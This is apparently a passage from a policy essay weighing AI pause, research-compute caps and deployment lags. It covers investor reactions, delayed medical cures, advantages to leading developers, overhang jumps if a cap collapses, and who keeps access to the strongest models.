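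Some critics think a pause still makes no sense. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, and that a pause would probably end the boom because investors frighten easily. AI would then improve only as fast as chips do. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it very unlikely that people would give up such a valuable technology for good, and thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little.

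wolajacy's worry about investment is reasonable if a pause also stops companies from earning money. It is less convincing if they can keep selling their existing models, especially if a cap on research leaves them with more computing power for customers.

The timing of a delay also matters. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a complete pause may not add time when capabilities are most dangerous, and prefers restrictions that change as AI develops. Safety researchers learn most from models that are already capable enough to cause trouble, so this favours a deployment lag, which lets them study a new model for weeks or months before it can help build a stronger one.

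### Later cures

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If medicines discovered with AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying them by a year would lead to roughly 600,000 preventable deaths.

Supporters of a cap can answer with the same arithmetic. With more than eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saves over 800,000 lives on average. A year's delay in AI might also delay some cures by less than a year, because testing a drug on patients takes years however quickly a computer finds it. But treatment could still come too late for some people, and both replies are much weaker against a pause that lasts for decades.

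A cap on research computing does the least damage to medicine. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research to about a fifth of a company's computing power raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so hospitals and laboratories could use existing models far more. A deployment lag lets them have new models immediately. Patients would go without stronger general-purpose models for as long as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues lasted.

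### Protection for the leaders

A cap could protect today's largest developers from new competitors. Those developers have already trained their best models and developed private methods, while a newcomer would have to catch up under the limit. A percentage cap on research computing would be particularly hard on a company that has no customers yet.

A capability ceiling lets other companies catch up with the leaders, who have to stop at it. Customers may soon have several equally good models to choose from. The leaders would keep their brands and customers but lose most of their technical advantage.

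Legislators can reduce the unfairness by exempting smaller companies, as SB 27 does with its $1 billion spending test. But a newcomer that grows past the threshold faces the limit just as it starts to challenge the leaders. Giving every company the same fixed amount of research computing would avoid this problem, as long as companies under common ownership had to share one allowance.

### A jump when the cap ends

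Unused chips and training methods can build up under a cap, creating an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that this overhang leads to a jump in AI capability only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the cap and developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how large the jump might be under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. The deal would hold back software from about 2030 but let computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would therefore be 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion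 would be roughly 600 times faster and could be over within a day. Companies would also have published methods too dangerous to use under the deal, and anyone who broke it could adopt them at once.

Forethought doubts that either country would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy the other's data centres if it cheated, because the attacker would lose its own data centres in return and the cheating country would keep its head start. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a lack of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion without the deal, the deal could cause the disaster it was meant to avoid.

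Forethought therefore leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but would find it much harder to destroy existing data centres. The drawbacks are that new software methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read.

A domestic cap would carry a smaller version of the same risk. If a government suddenly abolished a 15% limit on the share of computing power used for research, companies could go back to using 64%, more than four times the share, and they would also have all the chips they had bought in the meantime. Raising the limit in small steps on a published timetable would avoid most of the jump, unless a new government or a court cancelled the whole law at once.

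### Who gets the strongest models

If a regulator blocks only the release of the flaw-finding model, its developer and any government agency with access can still use it. A ban on building such models reduces this imbalance only if it also covers military and intelligence laboratories. Officials who exempted themselves would have a capability that nobody else could match. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's plan would address this partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

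Amodei's waiting period would also let a company keep its newest model to itself, as long as it didn't use the model to improve the next one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the wait but would have it begin only at public release. No model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that this would help developers learn how to make AI safe, because customers would find problems that the company's staff had missed.

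The rule rewards early release, but some models could help criminals as soon as they were released, so a regulator would need the power to block them. If the regulator judged the flaw-finding model too dangerous for the public, the developer could not use it to build a stronger one either, which would remove much of the commercial reason for keeping it secret. The developer could still use the model privately in other ways, such as searching for weaknesses in a competitor's software, unless the law restricted those uses as well.
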